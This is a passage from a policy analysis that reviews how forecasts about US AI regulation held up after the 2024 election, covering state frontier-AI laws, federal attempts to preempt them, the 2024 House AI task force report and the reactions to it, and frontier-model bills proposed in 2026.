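| States regulate AI faster | CAIP | California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws | Right |
| Other countries regulate AI faster | CAIP | The EU began enforcing some rules and postponed others | Mixed |
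| China and military AI take priority | CAIP, R Street | Trump ordered faster military adoption in NSPM-11 | Right |
| Limits on chip sales to China stay | Friedland | Trump let Nvidia sell China more powerful chips | Partly wrong |
| AI becomes a reason to loosen energy rules | R Street | Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 | Probably right |
| New appointees are "even-handed" | CAIP | The administration played down safety in 2025 | Wrong at first |

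Friedland's mistake about chips was reasonable. Trump's first administration had begun restricting China's access to important technology, and Trump had just picked two well-known China hawks, Marco Rubio and Michael Waltz, for senior posts. But in December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* reported that Nvidia had approval to sell its H200 chips to China. None of these forecasters had suggested that Trump could want to beat China and still allow the sale of American hardware to it.

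CAIP's forecast about other countries is harder to score, because the main foreign law, the European Union's AI Act, had passed before Trump's victory. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to it, which CSIS discussed in *Trump's Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays*. The resulting amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. But Europe became stricter with the companies CAIP worried about most, the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month.

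### State laws and the effort to stop them

State legislators had introduced 693 AI bills in 2024, up from 191 the year before, and enacted 113 of them, according to Transformer. That trend suggested more state laws under either candidate. CAIP went further and claimed that states would act because the federal government was doing less. That is plausible, and Axios (2025) noted the following August that states had been busy while Congress struggled to pass much. But California's legislature had passed SB 1047 while Biden was president and his order was in force, so Trump can't be the whole explanation.

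The new California and New York laws cover much of what CAIP wanted from Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

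Illinois came closest to CAIP's model legislation. Its law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

CAIP did not foresee how hard Washington would try to block state AI laws. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It had to fit the plan into a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd rule keeps most non-budget matters out of such bills. Transformer reported that the committee therefore rewrote the text to require states to observe the moratorium if they wanted certain federal broadband money. Congress did not pass the moratorium.

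Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that used federal funding and enforcement to pressure states, though the order could not cancel their laws. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois enacted its own that July. Meanwhile, the administration asked for legislation setting national standards for particular sectors that would override state AI laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and Other Developments* (2026).

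R Street had left this question open in 2024, and the administration answered it in favour of overriding the states. The fight has set back people on both sides who want some federal law. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, an August 2026 opinion article in Fortune, complained that Washington was using its political capital on federalism when it could have been working on oversight measures with broader support. CAIP's warning about the patchwork of state rules had come true, but it had become most useful to people who wanted to remove those rules before agreeing on federal ones.

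### "Minimal federal AI oversight"

CAIP ended its November 7 forecast by predicting "minimal federal AI oversight in the immediate future", with safety left to states, international bodies and the companies themselves. That described Trump's first sixteen months well. The day after the election, Axios had pointed out that repealing Biden's AI executive order would be "largely moot" for the many tasks already under way, but could remove the reporting requirements for developers of powerful models. Those requirements were the main federal obligation on AI companies, and after the repeal of the order behind them, what remained was mostly voluntary.

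The administration then changed course. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, it asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. By the order's terms, this was not a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The government cited national security and told the company to keep foreign nationals away from its models, according to Best Practice AI's *Anthropic Halts Models, Musk Becomes Trillionaire, and Bezos Bets on AI Shortage* (2026).

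Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models altogether until July 1, presumably because a company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

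The advisers' role is unclear. The news digest AI Weekly (2026) claimed in late May that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had killed a draft AI safety order in three phone calls. This is weak evidence, and if the calls did happen, they caused a delay of less than two weeks. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that by September Musk was supporting a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. It is therefore very difficult to judge whether CAIP's "exception" was right or wrong.

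News reports differ on whether Sacks remained AI czar after Trump made him co-chair of a science advisory council in March 2026. A presidential adviser said he would, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, but PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair* reported that he had left the role.

CAIP's prediction was correct as worded, because it covered only "the immediate future" and held for sixteen months. It would have been wrong as a forecast for Trump's whole term. CAIP had listed national security as a concern that would displace safety oversight, and for a while it did. But in 2026 the government intervened on national security grounds and held back a commercial AI model more forcefully than Biden's voluntary tests could have.

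It did so without the safeguards CAIP had wanted from a regulator. Congress had not defined the powers or set a standard companies could read in advance, and in early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

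## The House task force report and the case for legislation

Congress had to pass the binding federal rules that CAIP wanted, and the House's main study of AI came from the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. The task force ended its work by publishing its report on December 17, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025).

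The report has 15 chapters, on subjects from national security to farming, and 66 findings. Sources disagree on its length and its number of recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) lists 253 pages and 89 recommendations, while Kudrin and colleagues list 273 pages and 85 recommendations. The lower page count probably leaves out front matter or appendices. The safer figure for recommendations is 85, which also appears in the law firm Steptoe's issue-by-issue *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The figure of 89 seems to come from the publicity for the launch.

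### Sector by sector, a step at a time

The task force gave Congress seven principles, and most of the later argument was about two of them, sectoral regulation and incremental lawmaking. Under sectoral regulation, the agencies that already oversee an industry also oversee its AI. For example, bank regulators would check a model that approves loans, and health regulators would check one that reads scans. Congress would give these agencies money and expertise instead of creating a single AI regulator.

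Incremental lawmaking means passing limited laws as problems become clear. The members thought it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to settle AI policy in one year, and Fox News used the word in its headline, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. They had a decent reason for caution, since the durability that CAIP valued in statutes could also keep a bad AI law in place for decades.

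Many of the recommendations were modest. The report made only two brief recommendations on data privacy, which were to make data easier to share in ways that protect privacy and to pursue privacy laws that apply to every technology. The members mostly held back on copyright while the courts worked through lawsuits against AI companies. They were more concrete on civil rights, where they wanted people to stay involved in important decisions and regulators to have the skills to find discrimination by AI.

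The task force also found no good case for restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though it left room for restrictions later. Its members accepted that criminals could misuse such models and that foreign rivals could learn from them, but they thought openness helped research and small companies.

The task force described several ways Congress could preempt, or override, state laws. Congress could write uniform national rules, bar states from acting for a fixed period, or set a minimum or maximum standard. The members also saw a benefit in state laws, which can be more experimental than national ones. They recommended studying existing federal and state rules sector by sector.

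### CAIP's praise and its reservations

CAIP responded the same day with *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024). Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, called the report "a critical step forward" and welcomed its support for AI standards, evaluations and research. CAIP listed eight recommendations it supported, including action against deepfakes and human control over nuclear weapons. It was also pleased that the members accepted that some AI risks are "truly new" and might not fit existing rules.

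The second half of the statement was much more critical. CAIP had "serious reservations" about the "neglect of catastrophic risks" and noted that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once, in a footnote. That is weak evidence of neglect, since the task force did discuss weapons of mass destruction. CAIP's stronger complaints were that the members had assumed AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states through building such weapons, and had not discussed advanced AI agents escaping human control.

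Those omissions look worse now than they did then, because AI companies, which have their own reasons for doing so, have since brought to Congress the subjects that CAIP accused the House task force of skipping. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter urging Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, to prevent AI-enabled bioweapons. The same week, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, because AI that improves itself might arrive before most institutions were ready.

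CAIP proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration, with the power to issue regulations. This contradicted the task force's preference for existing regulators. CAIP didn't explain in the statement why those regulators would fail, but one good argument is that a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any industry before its release. The same model may later help with tax returns, software and chemistry homework, and no bank or health regulator has the job of checking whether it can also help someone make a nerve agent.

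CAIP's polite opening made its response easy to quote selectively. In their collection of reactions, Iyer and Hendrix printed CAIP's praise and left out everything about catastrophic risks and the new agency. Readers who saw CAIP's view only there would have thought it was satisfied with the report.

### The other reactions

Neil Chilson, who had attacked CAIP's model legislation earlier in the year, now worked on AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He noticed the same gap in the report as CAIP but approved of it. In a comment collected by Iyer and Hendrix, he praised the task force for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones.

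Business groups were also pleased. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own call for sector-specific rules. Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, thought the members had shown precisely what to regulate and who should do it. That overstates what the report achieved, because it recommended further study of one of the hardest questions, how to divide power between Washington and the states.

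The Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against heavy AI regulation, was most interested in open models and start-ups. In *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, it called the findings on both "excellent" but wanted Congress to override state AI laws in 2025. It warned that the most politically lopsided states would otherwise set the rules for everyone. Its example was California's SB 1047, which it misleadingly called "narrowly defeated", though only Governor Newsom's veto had stopped the bill.

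Adam Thierer of R Street liked the flexible approach too, but complained that the task force "completely punts" on state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, was more hopeful. MacKenzie reports in *House AI Task Force Releases Policy Plan* that ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the report "a full guidebook for the 119th Congress", which would begin in January. Carson expected "real legislative movement" in 2025. Kudrin and colleagues thought it unclear whether the report would influence Congress, given the new administration's dislike of regulation.

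Critics on the other side thought the task force had described harms but proposed little to address them. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found "few meaningful policy recommendations" and a heavy tilt towards adopting AI quickly, even where its benefits were unproven. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the task force's approach was "ex-post", meaning that regulators would act after a product had hurt someone. Fazlullah wanted safety requirements early in development and a national minimum standard that states could exceed.

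This was close to CAIP's complaint, but these critics worried about different dangers. Brennan wrote about discrimination and lost jobs. Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS said the real "x-risk" (existential risk) was the country's lack of data privacy. Many people wanted Congress to do more, but they would have struggled to agree on a first bill.

### What CAIP asked Congress to pass

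Over the autumn, CAIP had asked for funding and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. In the joint letter of November 22, it also asked for votes on bipartisan AI bills before the end of the year. These were smaller requests than one for a new agency.

The Senate Commerce Committee had already advanced four AI bills in July, according to the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP) catalogue. In September, CAIP welcomed another set of AI bills from the House science committee and asked House leadership for a prompt vote. Supporters of these bills therefore mainly needed floor time, which is scarce in December.

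Small bills often become law as part of a large one that Congress has to pass. At the end of 2024, the obvious candidates were a temporary spending bill and the annual defence bill. *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trump and Musk rejected the first version of the spending bill, and that the final compromise dropped several technology measures.

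The defence bill did pass. On December 23, CAIP called it "valuable yet incomplete" and turned its attention to the next year's version. Like CAIP, the AI Now Institute wanted stronger AI laws, but the institute's Brennan was far less happy with the bill because she thought it sped up the military's use of AI and strengthened the position of private contractors.

On December 20, CAIP also applauded the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill led by Senator Mitt Romney that would establish federal oversight of the most advanced models. CAIP said the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The claim about innovation is plausible if oversight covers only a few companies and the reviews are quick, but less plausible if a company has to hold back a finished model for months.

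The bill was narrower than CAIP's own proposals. It covered weapons and cyberattacks but not AI escaping human control, the same omission for which CAIP had criticised the task force three days earlier. CAIP was right to support it anyway, because a limited law could have created an office with the staff and authority to take on more later. But the bill had almost no chance of passing, because all unfinished bills would expire when that Congress ended two weeks later. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

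### "More than careful analysis"

CAIP's tone hardened in the new year. On January 7, 2025, it argued in an opinion article in The Hill, *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*, that after two years of deliberation the country needed "more than careful analysis". In a second article that day, CAIP warned that without a "legislative safety net" everyone was exposed to AI's unintended consequences.

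Nine days later CAIP asked Congress to renew the task force, despite having complained about too much analysis. A law needs votes from both parties, and the task force was one of the few places where Republicans and Democrats had worked on AI together. CAIP made roughly this point in the article's subtitle, writing that good AI governance needed broad support in Congress.

In December 2025, Jeffries announced a House Democratic commission on AI, with Lieu as one of its three co-chairs and other Democrats from the old task force in leadership roles, FGS Global reported. The commission can prepare bills for a future Democratic majority, but it can't do much to win Republican votes now.

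Kraus mentioned the report in half a sentence of AI Policy Weekly #77, the newsletter's farewell issue, between the laws Congress had passed and the bills still unpassed.

### Incremental laws or early ones

The task force worried that if Congress regulated too early, it might write rules for technology that would be obsolete by the time they applied, and burden small companies for nothing. CAIP worried that if Congress waited too long, the first clear proof of danger might be a disaster. Waiting for evidence works well when the early harms are small enough to learn from, as with deepfakes, but badly when the harm is a biological attack.

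Deepfakes are also the best example of the incremental method working. The Take It Down Act, the law on intimate images that Congress passed in the spring of 2025, deals with one demonstrable harm. It is the kind of law the task force members had in mind, though the task force deserves little credit for it, since senators had introduced the bill months before the report came out. Similar bills were still in progress in 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated that August, includes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which targets digital impersonation.

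Congress made no such progress on the companies that build the most powerful models. In 2025 much of the effort went into stopping states from regulating AI. After the ten-year moratorium failed in the summer, its supporters tried to put a similar measure into the defence bill and failed again, according to FGS Global. In September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, offered another approach, the SANDBOX Act. Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* describes the bill, which, as its name suggests, was about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules.

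In its March 2026 framework for national standards, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. Some of the framework's main provisions resembled the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn had just released. FGS Global reported that Sacks suggested Congress might pass bipartisan standards within several months.

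### The task force's chair changes course

In early June 2026 Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft was almost as long as the task force's report. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats co-sponsored it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The bill would require developers of frontier models to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before each release, and to report serious safety incidents to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. It would also give CAISI the legal basis CAIP had asked for in November 2024, along with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the institute's 2024 budget.

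The strongest part was a system of private audits. CAISI would license the auditors, and each frontier developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. If the plan wasn't good enough, the auditor would recommend changes. Transformer noted that the draft did not force companies to follow these recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

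The draft was very close to what CAIP had wanted, rather than leaving AI to each industry's regulators. Obernolte kept some of his incremental approach, since the draft regulated only a few companies and left most uses of AI alone. But for frontier models, he now supported the kind of advance check that his task force had not recommended.

In return, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years but still allow laws on how people use them. In 2024, the task force had listed a ban on state action for a fixed period as one option. Transformer warned that the ban might also block some child-safety laws without replacing them with an adequate federal rule.

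Safety advocates disagreed about the trade. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argued that the bill would start building federal machinery the country urgently needed, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste time. ARI, which had called the 2024 report a guidebook, opposed the bill. Leicht had the better argument if the audits were binding, because real federal checks would justify three years without new state laws. If the audits were only advisory, the states would have given up a lot for little in return.

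The advocates had little influence over the result. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Transformer predicted that the bill probably wouldn't advance, and by early December it had not become law.

Transformer then surveyed the newest proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It described three, all of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The June draft is included here for comparison:

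| Proposal | Main features | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June draft) | Safety plans, incident reports and private audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger laws in place |
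| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger laws in place |

CAIP has had the stronger argument about how to design a law, since the leading proposals all treat frontier models as a separate problem that needs its own federal overseer. The task force can fairly reply that waiting improved the bills. The June draft borrowed its reporting rules from California and New York, and its audits went further than those in Illinois. But Congress learned how to make these improvements from state laws, which many of the report's admirers had wanted to stop.

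Waiting also meant that the administration had to use export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, because Congress had given it no law written for the purpose. A new statute would not fix this quickly. Only one Republican supported the SAFE AI Act in December 2026. Even if Congress had passed it that month, most of its measures would not have started until 18 months later, in mid-2028, three and a half years after the task force published its report.
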